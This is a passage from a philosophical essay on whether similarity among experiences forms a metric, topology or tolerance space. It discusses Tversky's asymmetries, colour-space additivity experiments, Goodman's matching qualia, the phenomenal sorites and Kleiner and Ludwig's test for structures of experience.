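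Tversky's study of letters with Yoav Cohen is closer to perception than ratings of countries, which draw on what people know about politics and geography. Thirty-two people saw two block letters, each for about a millisecond on a noisy screen, and pressed a key to indicate whether the letters were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard that the participant knew in advance. Participants wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. The standard came first for half the participants and second for the rest, so the order of presentation does not explain the difference.

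Eleanor Rosch found an asymmetry in how people judge the difference between two colours, a result Tversky also discusses. She fixed one colour on a board and asked people to place another at a distance that represented how different the two felt. They left less distance between a pure red and an off-red when the pure red was fixed than when the off-red was.

Tversky explained these results by treating each item as a set of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

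S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B contains the shared features, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient the features are, and θ, α and β are weights. People attend more to the subject of a comparison than to its referent, so α is larger than β. Suppose each feature adds 1 to f, a has four features, b has seven, and they share three. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, S(a, b) is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, while S(b, a) is 3 − 2 − 0.25 = 0.75. The less salient item is more similar to the more salient one than the reverse, as in the experiments. When people judge how similar a and b are to each other, neither is the subject, so α = β and the asymmetry disappears.

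Grammar may account for some of the findings. *similar and similar concepts* reports five experiments in which Tversky's effect also appeared for 20 words that seem symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". Nobody concludes that equality has a direction, so the ratings of countries may reflect what English speakers convey by their choice of subject. This objection does not apply to the letters, where participants only pressed a key, or to Rosch's board.

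Even a real asymmetry need not affect the topology. Suppose that on some scale the distance from a lower point to a higher one is always twice the distance back. Measuring in either direction then gives the same open sets, because the two distances never differ by more than a factor of two. The topologies can differ if the ratio is unbounded. Suppose the distance from x up to y is y − x, but every distance downwards is 1. Small balls around x then contain points just above x and none just below. Measuring towards x reverses this, so the two directions give different topologies. Error rates of 17.1% and 12.4% do not suggest an unbounded ratio.

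### When a detour is too short

Tversky adapted an example from William James to question the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems greater than the distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia combined. Tversky offered this as grounds for doubt rather than a refutation, because the distances have no numerical values to add.

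Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, supplied numbers by assuming that similarity declines exponentially with distance, so that Sim = e^(−d). The triangle inequality then becomes

Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C).

Under the exponential formula, if A and B have similarity 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.64. In one study, 431 people recruited online rated the similarity of pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The pairs came from 19 triplets of countries or from 21 triplets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. The ratings violated this inequality in some cases. That conclusion depends on the formula and on treating a rating as a measured quantity, with equal steps and a true zero.

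Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, paired the triangle inequality with *segmental additivity*, the assumption that distances add up along a straight segment. They used house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms that varied in two separable attributes, which people can attend to one at a time. They collected judgments of similarity and dissimilarity, classifications, inferences and recognition errors. On all these measures, items differing in both attributes were less alike than the two assumptions together allow.

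The conflict can be shown with four imaginary plants, each described by two numbers, one for its pot and one for its leaves: p = (0, 0), q = (2, 0), r = (2, 2), and e = (1, 1), which is halfway between p and r. Additivity requires d(p, r) = d(p, e) + d(e, r). The triangle inequality requires d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r). If people find p less like e than like q, and r less like e than like q, because a small change in both attributes seems greater to them than a larger change in one, then d(p, e) + d(e, r) is greater than d(p, q) + d(q, r), and the two requirements cannot both hold. The argument depends only on the order of the judgements, so it holds even if the sizes of the ratings are unreliable.

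We can keep either additivity or the triangle inequality by giving up the other. Let Δx and Δy be the differences in the two attributes, and let d = (√Δx + √Δy)². Then p and r are 8 apart, which equals the length of the route through e (4 + 4), so additivity holds. But the route through q is only 2 + 2 = 4, so the triangle inequality fails. If we take the square root of every distance, the direct distance and the route through q both become 2.83, so the triangle inequality holds. The route through e becomes 2 + 2 = 4, which is more than 2.83, so additivity fails. The order of the pairs by distance stays the same. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, likewise describe a natural metric for similarity that lacks additive segments.

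### Large colour differences

Separable attributes, those that are perceptually distinct, might be a special case. Hyman and Well, in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, found that straight-line (Euclidean) distance suited judgements of single colour patches. When the two dimensions were perceptually distinct, *city-block* distance, which adds the differences along each dimension, worked better. Colour is therefore a favourable case for a single distance, but additivity fails for colour too.

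Since the nineteenth century, theorists have usually modelled colour space as *Riemannian*. In such a space, the scale for small distances can vary from place to place, and the distance between two colours is the length of the shortest path between them. So if B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distance from A to C equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

Bujack and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, tested whether perceived differences between greys add up. Participants recruited online saw three greys in a row and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. There were 320 triads, each participant saw at most 70, and each triad received between 200 and 350 responses. The outer greys were up to 30 units from the middle one on a standard lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The researchers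 fitted one model in which differences add up and another in which a function could also shrink or stretch them. The second model predicted the answers better, and its function shrank large differences. A large difference in grey thus looks smaller than the sum of the smaller differences that make it up, an effect known as *diminishing returns*.

The vision scientist David Brainard found the test compelling but noted two gaps. The study assumed that the shortest path between two greys passes only through greys. This is plausible, but Brainard observed in *Proximity matters* that nobody had measured it. The study also pooled many people's answers, and a group could conceivably show diminishing returns even if no individual did.

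In *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a calibrated monitor with 34 students, one of whom they excluded. A model that used the lightness scale unchanged predicted 63.0% of the answers. Rescaling the greys raised this to 65.1%, and shrinking large differences as well raised it to 66.4%. Only the last gain bears on additivity, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.061). But the fitted function had the expected shape, so the replication supports the original result, though not very strongly on its own.

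In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), Stark, Turton and Bujack extended the test to a line of colours from green to pink and another from blue to orange, with 755 participants and about 120 responses per triad. Diminishing returns appeared on both lines, but to different degrees, and the function fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well. No single rule for shrinking a Riemannian distance therefore works throughout colour space. In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (2025), Bujack, Stark and colleagues define hue, saturation and lightness from distances alone. For example, they identify the grey at each level of lightness as the colour of that lightness closest to black. A topology is not enough for this definition, because it does not determine which colour is closest.

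### What a square root can repair

Diminishing returns violates additivity, but a metric does not have to be additive. If every distance between the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line is replaced with its square root, the two steps are still 1 each, but the distance from 0 to 2 is now 1.41 instead of 2. The ball that had radius r now has radius √r and contains the same points, so the open sets do not change, and neither does the order of the distances. A defender of a topology on colours can therefore accept all the results of the grey experiments.

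The defender does lose the idea that distance is the length of a path. If we divide the stretch from 0 to 1 into n equal steps, each step has length √(1/n) under the new metric, so their total length is √n, which grows without limit as n increases. The square root is an extreme case, and other functions that shrink large differences leave paths with finite lengths. The variation that Stark and colleagues found between the two colour lines doesn't threaten the topology either, as long as differences that shrink to zero on one measure also shrink to zero on the other.

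Sometimes a higher root is necessary. In Yearsley and colleagues' formula, similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 correspond to distances of 0.22, 0.22 and 1.20, which violate the triangle inequality. Square roots give 0.47, 0.47 and 1.10, which still violate it. Cube roots give 0.61, 0.61 and 1.06, which satisfy it. For finitely many items at non-zero distances, a high enough root always works, because all the distances approach 1 as the root increases.

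Taking roots doesn't help if the steps of a detour have length zero. Suppose people judge any two figures by whichever respect makes them most alike. A red square and a red circle are then at distance zero because they have the same colour, and a red circle and a blue circle are at distance zero because they have the same shape. The red square and the blue circle differ in both respects, so the distance between them is greater than zero. Since the root of zero is zero, the detour through the red circle stays shorter than the direct distance however often one takes roots. Roots also fail if two clearly different experiences have intermediates as close as one likes to both, which cannot happen in a metric space.

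Taking roots also does not remove asymmetries or circles, because it never changes the order of distances. The reply also assumes that the function relating the two distances is continuous at zero. If every difference, however slight, counted for at least some fixed amount, each experience would be isolated, as under d*. The grey experiments cannot rule this out, because their smallest difference was 2.5 units and people cannot tell sufficiently similar greys apart. These experiments do not refute the topological claim, partly because it concerns differences smaller than any they used.

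### Similar in what respect?

The example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia depends on switching from geography to politics halfway through. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought such shifts revealed a general defect in the notion of similarity. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he considered the luggage at an airport. An onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Calling two bags similar conveys almost nothing until we say in what respect. Once we do, Goodman argued, "similar" adds little to the statement that both bags have that property.

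Counting shared properties does not measure how similar two things are. If any set of things counts as a property, every pair of things shares the same number of properties. For example, if the only things are red, orange and blue, then red and orange share two sets, {red, orange} and the set of all three. Red and blue also share two, {red, blue} and the set of all three. With n things, each pair shares 2^(n−2) sets. Orange is more like red than blue is only if some properties matter more than others, and we have to specify which ones do.

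The usual reply is that limiting the comparison to one sense and one task fixes the respect in which experiences are compared. Someone asked which of two coloured patches is more like a third in colour has to ignore who owns them. There is some evidence that this gives stable results. *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries* (2020) argues that the geometry of colour stays the same across various experimental tasks, and therefore belongs more to the experience of colour than to the behaviour the experimenter requests.

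Other studies suggest that the task and the background matter more than that. *The origin of color categories* proposes that it may be impossible to build a colour space with equal steps for small and large differences across many tasks, because the brain doesn't use colour in that way, and instead uses a space suited to one task. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* finds that the boundaries between colour categories influence large differences more than small ones. *The quantum nature of color perception* (2025) illustrates the *crispening effect*, in which the same two colour stimuli look more or less different depending on their background. The reply to Goodman can account for this by specifying the background along with the sense and the task, but the resulting map then covers only those conditions.

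The reply does not extend to total experiences, where no single sense or task determines the respect in which they are compared. Suppose someone sees a red book while feeling a mild ache in the shoulder. Their experience could change in colour, if the book were orange instead, or in pain, if the ache were gone. Say the colour change measures 2 and the pain change measures 3. If the overall distance is the sum of the colour and pain distances, the colour change is smaller. If colour counts double, the colour change measures 4 and the pain change is smaller. Nothing in the experiences seems to fix the right weights, so it is unclear how the order claim applies here.

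Weights may not be enough anyway. In a normed vector space, adding the same element h to two experiences x and y leaves the distance between them unchanged, because (x + h) − (y + h) = x − y. But in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, Gati and Tversky tested 244 students with forms and figures and found that adding a new dimension with the same value for both items made them more similar. If total experiences behave like those figures, adding the same hum to two scenes might make them more alike.

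Goodman's objection threatens the topology less than it threatens the order. If colour and pain are the only respects, every choice of positive weights gives the same open sets, because a sequence of experiences converges exactly when it converges in both colour and pain. A theorist still has to decide which respects count, since leaving out pain would merge experiences that differ only in pain. But if there are finitely many respects, the theorist doesn't have to decide how much each one counts. If there are infinitely many, such as the brightness at each place in the visual field, the way they are combined can affect the topology, as it did for the shrinking bright spot.

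## Neighbours that cannot be told apart

Judging how similar two colours are requires a scale, or at least a third colour for comparison, but we can judge whether they look the same without either. Nelson Goodman tried to map all of experience using only judgements of sameness, long before he attacked the notion of similarity.

### Goodman's matching qualia

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Goodman builds concrete experiences out of qualia. A coloured spot at a moment, for example, is the sum of a colour, a place in the visual field and a time. He then wants to map each kind of quale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes the aim as giving every quale a unique position, with nearness representing likeness.

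The map is built from the relation of *matching*. Two qualia match when a subject who compares them directly cannot tell them apart. Every quale matches itself, and if x matches y, then y matches x. Iommi Amunátegui (2013), in *Nelson Goodman's qualia and the Discrete Cat Mapping*, restates the construction using a row of numbered qualia, where each matches those up to four places away. The *manor* of a quale is the sum of everything that matches it. The manor of 1 therefore runs from 1 to 5, that of 2 from 1 to 6, and that of 10 from 6 to 14.

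Goodman counts qualia as identical only if they match exactly the same qualia. Qualia 1 and 2 match each other, but 6 matches 2 and does not match 1, so 1 and 2 are different qualia. Someone who cannot tell 1 from 2 side by side can still discover that they differ by comparing each with 6.

One simple way to recover degrees of likeness from this yes-or-no relation is to count the qualia that match one member of a pair but not the other. For 10 and 11 there are two (6 and 15), and for 10 and 12 there are four (6, 7, 15 and 16). The count is a metric. It is zero only when the manors are the same, and any quale that separates x from z must also separate x from y or y from z, which gives the triangle inequality. But the count does not always track distance along the row. Only one quale separates 1 from 2, so neighbours at the end of the row get a lower count than neighbours in the middle. And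 once two manors have nothing in common, moving the qualia further apart no longer raises the count. For longer distances, one can count the matches needed to get from one quale to the other, which is three for 1 and 10 (by way of 5 and 9).

Goodman designed his calculus for finite sets, in which two qualia need not have another between them. Like any metric on finitely many points, his map therefore shows how near qualia are to each other but gives no informative topology. He also admitted that much of the map is guesswork. Nobody compares more than two or three very similar qualia at once, so the mapmaker has to interpolate, and treating a quale seen today as the one seen yesterday is partly a "decree".

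### Three weights

The construction depends on matching not being *transitive*. x can match y, and y can match z, even when x does not match z. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré describes an experiment with weights of 10, 11 and 12 grams. People could not distinguish the first from the second, or the second from the third, but easily distinguished the first from the third. He wrote the result as A = B, B = C, A < C, and called it the formula of the *physical continuum*.

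Poincaré thought the formula intolerable, since things equal to a third thing ought to be equal to each other. We avoid the contradiction by supposing that A and B do differ but that we cannot sense the difference. A better instrument does not remove the problem, because a microscope that separates A from B will reveal some D between them that we cannot distinguish from either. He thought the mathematical continuum came from inserting new terms in this way without end.

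A *tolerance relation* is one that holds between everything and itself, and holds in both directions whenever it holds in one. A set with such a relation is a *tolerance space*. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman introduced the term in the early 1960s for a theory of vision. According to *Tolerances induced by irredundant coverings* (2014), he did so because the retina's separate receptors limit which points a person can distinguish. *Tolerance spaces* (2012) traces the idea to Poincaré, whom Zeeman did not mention.

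The standard example is the relation between two points that lie within a fixed distance of each other, which is usually not transitive because small distances add up. *Tolerance Relations and Quantization* (2021) gives *ultrametric* spaces as an exception. In these spaces, the distance from x to z is never more than the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z, so a chain of small steps never leads far from where it started.

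A tolerance relation is enough to tell a line from a ring. Poincaré counts a collection of sensations as a continuum if one can pass between any two of them by steps too small to notice. He then asks what it takes to cut such a continuum. Suppose brightnesses run from 0 to 10 and match when they differ by at most 1. If brightness 5 is removed, any chain of matches from 2 to 8 must still include a brightness between 4 and 6, and every brightness in that range matches 5. Poincaré therefore regards the continuum as cut in two. To cut a ring of hues, as with any circle, two elements must be removed. He also uses cuts to define dimension. A continuum has one dimension if finitely many distinguishable elements can cut it, and two if the cut itself has to be a one-dimensional continuum.

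### Too many open sets or too few

Topological neighbourhoods are defined using open sets, and one might try to take these directly from the manors. Suppose brightness can be any real number, as on a logarithmic scale with no lowest value, and two brightnesses match when they differ by at most 1. The manor of x is then the interval from x − 1 to x + 1, including both ends.

If every manor is open, the intersection of any two manors is open too. The manor of 3 runs from 2 to 4 and the manor of 5 from 4 to 6, so they share only the point 4. Every other point is likewise the intersection of two manors. Each single brightness is therefore open, and the topology is discrete. In a discrete topology, brightnesses that nobody can tell apart are as isolated from one another as very different ones.

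The other obvious rule is that a set is open only if it contains everything that matches any of its members. An open set that contains 4 must then contain every brightness from 3 to 5, so it must also contain every brightness from 2 to 6, and so on without limit. The only open sets are therefore the empty set and the whole line. Every brightness has the whole line as its only neighbourhood, so in this topology darkness and the searchlight are no further apart than two matching greys.

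Whether brightness is an unbroken line or a scatter of isolated points depends on a seemingly minor detail, whether a pair that differs by exactly 1 matches. If brightnesses match only when they differ by *less than* 1, the manors leave out their end points. The manors of 3 and 4.9 then share the stretch between 3.9 and 4, without its ends. Such overlaps can be as short as one likes, and they generate the usual topology of the line, unlike in the first result. No experiment could establish whether a difference of exactly 1 counts as a match, because in repeated trials people tell a pair apart more often as the difference grows, and the experimenter chooses the success rate at which a pair stops counting as a match.

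Resende's idea that open sets are what a subject can verify suggests a different rule. A subject who notices a difference has verified it, but failing to notice one verifies nothing. So the open sets should be built from the sets of experiences a subject can tell apart from a given one. Suppose hues form a ring 12 units round and match when they are at most 1 unit apart. The hues that match a given hue form an arc of length 2, and finitely many such arcs can cover everything except an arbitrarily short open arc. The rule therefore yields the usual topology of the ring. But it is just as sensitive to the borderline case, in the opposite direction, because if hues exactly 1 unit apart don't match, each hue on its own is an open set.

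### A closure that keeps growing

A pretopology, which is a weaker structure than a topology, avoids both extremes. In a topology, taking the *closure* of a set adds whatever points the set needs to be closed, so taking the closure again adds nothing, whereas in a pretopology it may add more points.

*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* constructs one from a yes-or-no relation of similarity, following a 2019 proposal by Robert Prentner. The steps are these:

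- x is *part* of y if everything similar to x is also similar to y;
- x and y are *linked* if some z is similar to both, and every part of z is similar to x or to y;
- the closure of a set contains everything linked to at least one of its members.

If x and y are each part of the other, they are similar to exactly the same qualia, which is Goodman's condition for being one quale.

Two brightnesses count as similar here if they differ by at most 1. No manor contains another, so each brightness has only itself as a part. Two brightnesses are linked whenever a third is similar to both, which happens when they differ by at most 2. The closure of the single brightness 4 therefore runs from 2 to 6. Closing that set gives 0 to 8, and closing again gives −2 to 10. In a topology, closing a set a second time adds nothing, so the construction does not produce a topology here. Kleiner points out that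 it need not, although Prentner took it to do so.

Sossinsky (1986), in *Tolerance Space Theory and Some Applications*, describes a simpler operation that behaves similarly. *Widening* a set adds everything that matches one of its members. Widening the brightness 4 gives the range from 3 to 5, and widening again gives the range from 2 to 6.

In Kleiner's pretopology, the smallest neighbourhood of 4 is the stretch from 2 to 6. This fits the idea of "the experiences near this one" better than a single point or the whole line would. But the stretch is a neighbourhood only of 4, since a neighbourhood of 5, for example, has to reach 7. In a topology, a neighbourhood of a point contains an open set that includes the point, and it is a neighbourhood of every point in that set.

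Continuity also changes, so that a function from brightnesses to brightnesses is continuous if it always sends values at most 2 apart to values at most 2 apart. Rounding every brightness down to a whole number is continuous in this sense, although it jumps at each whole number and is discontinuous in the usual topology. Sossinsky accepts this for tolerance spaces in general, holding that the functions that matter are those whose jumps are small enough to tolerate.

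The drawback is that the scale is fixed, so the structure does not distinguish a sequence of brightnesses that converges to 4 from one that wanders between 3 and 5 forever. Kleiner offers the yes-or-no relation as a simplification for teaching and says that real similarity seems to come in degrees.

### Whether looking the same is transitive

All this assumes that Poincaré's formula is correct, as most philosophers did after Goodman. Michael Dummett argued in 1975 that looking the same is not transitive, using the example of something that moves too slowly for anyone to see it moving. It looks to be in the same position from one second to the next, but after a while it looks to be somewhere else. If looking the same were transitive, the unnoticed steps could never add up to a noticeable change.

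A paradox follows, known as the *phenomenal sorites*. Chuard and Corry's *Looks Non-transitive!* presents it with thirty patches that run from red to yellow, each of which looks the same as the next. Patch 1 looks red. It seems that if two patches look the same and one looks red, the other must look red too. Applying this principle twenty-nine times leads to the conclusion that patch 30 looks red, but it plainly looks yellow. Dummett concluded that there are no phenomenal qualities of the traditional kind. Goodman and others also used non-transitivity to argue against subjective or observational properties, according to Drai's *The phenomenal sorites and response dependence* (2007).

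De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, defend Crispin Wright's proof that indiscriminability is not transitive. The proof assumes that some physical quantity varies continuously, and that a subject can tell two of its values apart but cannot tell apart any values that differ by less than some amount d. A chain of steps smaller than d can then join the two distinguishable values. Each member of the chain looks the same as the next, but the first does not look the same as the last.

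Any such chain contains a set of three like Poincaré's weights: the starting point, the first member that looks different from it, and the member just before that one, which matches both. The long series is therefore possible only if the three-member case is. Speaks (2009) observes in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua* that many people find the long series obviously possible, but that the three-member case is not obviously possible.

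Delia Graff Fara argues in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001) that looking the same is transitive. According to Chuard and Corry, she regards it as a truism that if two things look the same in colour and one looks red, so does the other, and she would rather give up the paradoxical series than the truism. She also attacks the assumption about d. If every sufficiently small change looked like no change, an object that did not change would always look unchanged, and illusions show that this is false. Perhaps experience cannot *represent* a change smaller than a certain size, but then it may change in jumps. If a single jump makes an object look different at the start and end of a minute, then at every moment in between it looks different from how it looks at the start or at the end, so no three moments are related as the weights are.

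Chuard and Corry reply that the truism is compatible with non-transitivity. Patches 5, 6 and 7 could behave like the weights and all look red. They repair the assumption about d by saying that a small enough change in an object cannot produce, in the normal way, any change in experience. This helps less than it seems to, because identity is transitive. If the experience stays exactly the same through two successive small changes, it is the same at the end as at the beginning. So "looks the same" can be non-transitive only if it means something weaker than "produces the same experience".

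Diana Raffman proposes instead that a patch's look can depend on what the viewer is comparing it with. Patch 6 may look one way beside patch 5 and slightly different beside patch 7. The three judgements then do not concern three fixed looks, so they do not violate transitivity. Context certainly can have this effect. Chuard and Corry mention a uniform grey strip between a lighter strip and a darker one, which looks darker at the end next to the lighter strip. But the neighbours in that illusion contrast strongly, so it does not show that the same thing happens with patches that barely differ. Whether such shifts occur in every apparent failure of transitivity is an empirical question.

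The hour hand of a clock seems to stand still over any twenty seconds, yet over an hour it seems to have moved. De Clercq and Horsten think the hand really does look to be in the same place after twenty seconds. Fara prefers to say that its apparent position changes and that we fail to notice. De Clercq and Horsten find this absurd, because it means that we lack direct access to whether two things look the same to us.

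But Goodman's qualia already involve something similar, because two of them can match and still be different. He and Fara both need a transitive relation and a non-transitive one. For Goodman these are being the same quale and matching, and for Fara they are looking the same and not noticing a difference. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of relation should be called "looking the same". In *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, Deutsch (2005) makes the more radical claim that sameness of phenomenal character is itself not transitive. If so, phenomenal characters cannot be the points of any space, because identity between points is transitive.

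### What smoothness reveals

If matching is not transitive, a change made of finitely many steps can look perfectly smooth, provided each step is too small to notice. The smooth look of a sunset is then not evidence for or against the claim that colour qualia form a mathematical continuum. De Clercq and Horsten interpret Wright's talk of continuous change as meaning only change without apparent abruptness. A tolerance space or a pretopology is enough to represent continuity in this sense.

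If matching is transitive, the manors divide experiences into separate groups, and all the constructions above agree. The open sets are the unions of these groups, whether one declares the manors open, requires open sets to contain everything that matches their members, or takes Kleiner's closure. Each look is therefore isolated from every other. Goodman's construction also becomes trivial, because qualia that match would match exactly the same qualia and so be identical. Every quale would match only itself, so no path of matches would connect different qualia.

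So if Fara is right, matching contains no information about neighbourhoods, and continuity has to be explained another way. Her own criterion, which *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009) quotes, uses amounts of apparent change. A spectrum looks continuous if, for any positive amount of change, there is a width such that the colour looks to change by less than that amount across any narrower region. No region has to look uniform. The criterion is close to the usual definition of continuity, and it requires apparent differences of every size. De Clercq and Horsten object that a related condition of hers, on which every apparent change contains a smaller one, contradicts any lower limit on the changes we can perceive. Fara can keep the condition only by allowing apparent differences that nobody notices.

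### From a colour to a sound

Goodman also used matching to separate the kinds of quale. A *clan* is a collection that cannot be divided into two parts with no match between them. For example, two qualia that do not match each other form a clan with a third that matches both. A *category* is a clan that contains everything matching any of its members. According to Iommi Amunátegui, Goodman held that a series of matches can lead from any colour to any other, but never from a colour to a time. Colours and times therefore belong to different categories.

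By this definition, a gap would also split a sense into separate categories. If no brightness between 4 and 6 were possible, the brightnesses below and above the gap would form two categories, although both would be visual. Goodman allows a sense to have several categories, and defines the realm of visual qualities by listing the categories it includes.

Stanley's space is connected, since any experience in the cone can fade into any other through the origin. This can be consistent with Goodman's separate categories if Stanley is mapping total experiences and Goodman is mapping single qualities. Suppose a total experience consists of one brightness and one loudness, each from 0 to 10, and that every combination is possible. Two total experiences match when both their brightnesses and their loudnesses match, which is Sossinsky's rule for products of tolerance spaces. If levels one apart match,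 someone can go from a bright light in silence, (10, 0), to a loud tone in darkness, (0, 10), in ten matching steps, through (9, 1), (8, 2) and so on. The total experiences therefore form one connected space, even though no brightness matches a loudness and the single qualities remain in two separate categories.

The disagreement returns if the single qualities share a zero point. In one of Kleiner's examples, every quale fades towards the same neutral quale as its intensity falls. A sufficiently faint light and a sufficiently faint tone would both match that neutral quale, so a path of matches would connect the light to the tone, and Goodman's categories would merge. One can keep them apart by denying that darkness and silence are the same quale, which is plausible because a person can experience either without the other. But Goodman's separation of colours from sounds is no reason to exclude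 the origin from a space of total experiences.

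## Which topology belongs to experience

Matching brightnesses produced three topologies: one that isolates every brightness, one in which the whole line is the only neighbourhood, and the usual topology of the line. All three satisfy the rules for open sets. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that satisfying such rules is no evidence that a structure belongs to experience, and propose a stricter test.

### What the axioms leave open

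Kleiner and Ludwig think recent proposals tend to rely on two conditions. The points of a structure must correspond to *aspects* of experience, a neutral term for qualia, qualities and phenomenal properties, and the axioms for that kind of structure must hold. Stanley's topology meets the first condition because its points are qualia, and it meets the second if its open sets satisfy the axioms of a topology. Clark's quality spaces, which use a metric, meet both. Kleiner and Ludwig accept the conditions as necessary but give three reasons why they are not sufficient.

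Incompatible topologies on the same set of qualia can meet the conditions, so the conditions don't determine which one is right. For example, suppose X is a set of more than two qualia. If every subset of X is open, the topology is discrete. If X is instead divided into two nonempty parts, A and B, and only the empty set, A, B and X are open, the topology is not discrete.

The conditions also permit arbitrary redefinitions. If d is a metric on qualia, so is any positive multiple of d. A theorist can even assign each quale x an arbitrary positive number f(x) and replace d(a, b) with (f(a) + f(b)) · d(a, b). The result can violate the triangle inequality, but it still meets the conditions if the theorist drops that inequality from the axioms. For example, if three qualia lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with f equal to 10 at the ends and 1 in the middle, the new distance between the ends is 20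 × 2 = 40, but the path through the middle is only 11 + 11 = 22 long.

Finally, this argument uses no information about experience, so the same few lines would give a discrete topology to colours, aches or moods. Kleiner and Ludwig attribute this to the conditions, which specify which things the structure relates but not how those things are related in experience.

Stanley's requirement that addition and scaling be continuous is a partial defence, because it excludes the discrete topology. But a theorist can choose the rules for addition and scaling as freely as the topology. If there are as many qualia as points in some cone, any one-to-one pairing between them gives the qualia the whole structure of the cone, so an arbitrary pairing might make a toothache exactly twice the smell of coffee. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's claim that we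 know only the structure of the physical world. Kleiner (2025) argues that the problem does not arise for consciousness if researchers define structures of experience in the right way.

### A test based on variations

Kleiner and Ludwig's proposed definition starts from a set of experiences that one subject can have. Each experience has a set of aspects, some of which apply only to other aspects. For example, one colour can look less like crimson than another does, and this relation can't exist without the colours.

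A *variation* changes one experience into another and pairs aspects of the first with aspects of the second. The pairing is needed because one experience can change into another in several ways. If two chips swap colours, the same colours are present before and after, and only the pairing records the swap. An aspect can also be left unpaired, as when it disappears.

Let S be a relation that holds of the aspects b₁, …, bₘ, and let v be a variation that pairs them with v(b₁), …, v(bₘ). Then:

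- v *preserves* S if S also holds of v(b₁), …, v(bₘ);
- v *changes* an aspect a if a holds of b₁, …, bₘ but not of v(b₁), …, v(bₘ);
- a is an *S-aspect* if the variations that change a are exactly the ones that fail to preserve S.

A structure belongs to experience if its points are aspects of the experience and each of its relations or functions has an S-aspect, meaning something in the experience that changes exactly when the structure is lost.

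Relative similarity passes this test. In the example, a subject sees three colour chips, one of which, the reference, always has the same colour. If the reference is crimson, b₁ < b₂ means that b₁ looks less like crimson than b₂ does. If the other chips are green and scarlet, then green < scarlet. Swapping their colours preserves neither the relation nor the experienced similarity, because scarlet < green is false. Replacing green with blue and scarlet with pink preserves both, provided that blue looks less like crimson than pink does. Since no colour looks less like crimson than itself, < is a *strict partial order* if it is also transitive.

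The proof is short because Kleiner and Ludwig define < by the aspect that has to match it. The substantial claim is that relative similarity is part of the experience. A critic could say that the viewer experiences only three colours and then judges which two are more alike. The order would then be a structure of judgements and would fail the test.

Transitivity is also uncertain. Kleiner and Ludwig call it an empirical question and assume it for their example. In each experience the subject sees only two chips besides the reference, so checking transitivity for three colours takes at least three experiences, and a colour may look different beside different chips. Goldstone and colleagues found reliable circles in judgements of similarity to a single target, where A is judged closer to the target than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A. Where such circles occur, < is not an order, though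 it can still belong to experience.

### From an order to neighbourhoods

Each reference colour has its own similarity order, and together these orders could define a topology without any numbers. A set of colours would be open if, for every colour b in it, there is some other colour c such that the set contains every colour more like b than c is. The colour c limits the neighbourhood of b as a radius limits a ball.

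Unions of such sets are open. A colour b in the intersection of two open sets has two limits, c₁ from one set and c₂ from the other. If c₁ is more like b than c₂ is, transitivity ensures that every colour more like b than c₁ is also more like b than c₂, so c₁ is a limit for b in the intersection. This step can fail if similarity judgements are circular, so whether similarity yields a topology depends partly on the transitivity that Kleiner and Ludwig assume.

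This topology would express the claim that similar colours lie close together, but it probably fails their test, which requires every open set to have an aspect of its own. One such set contains the colours that are more like crimson than brick red is. Someone who sees a scarlet patch, with no crimson or brick red in view, would have to experience a quality that is present with every colour in the set and with no colour outside it. A general look of redness might be such a quality for the set of all reds, but an arbitrary narrow range of reds seems to have none.

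A defender of the topology can reply that the test is too strict. The open sets follow from the similarity orders by a fixed rule, so if the orders belong to experience, the topology adds nothing arbitrary. But Kleiner and Ludwig required a separate aspect behind every set in order to stop redefinitions, so a defender who drops that requirement needs another way to exclude the bad ones.

### Why a metric fails the test

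In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, Kleiner and Ludwig applied the test to metrics, in a section that the published version omits. They give two reasons why a metric is not a structure of experience. First, one of a metric's domains is the real numbers, which mathematicians construct from simpler things, for example as classes of sequences of fractions, and no aspect of experience seems to be such a class. Second, even if the distances were whole numbers, the matching aspect would have to be an experience of two qualities as being a certain number apart, but colours can only look more or less alike.

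Lengths have real-number ratios because we can lay them end to end and compare the results, even though no length is a class of sequences of fractions. The argument from construction would wrongly rule out these ratios too. The argument from experience is stronger because it does not depend on what numbers are. If either argument is right, Stanley's cone also fails, because its scaling multiplies experiences by real numbers. The cone's topology, considered alone, might not fail.

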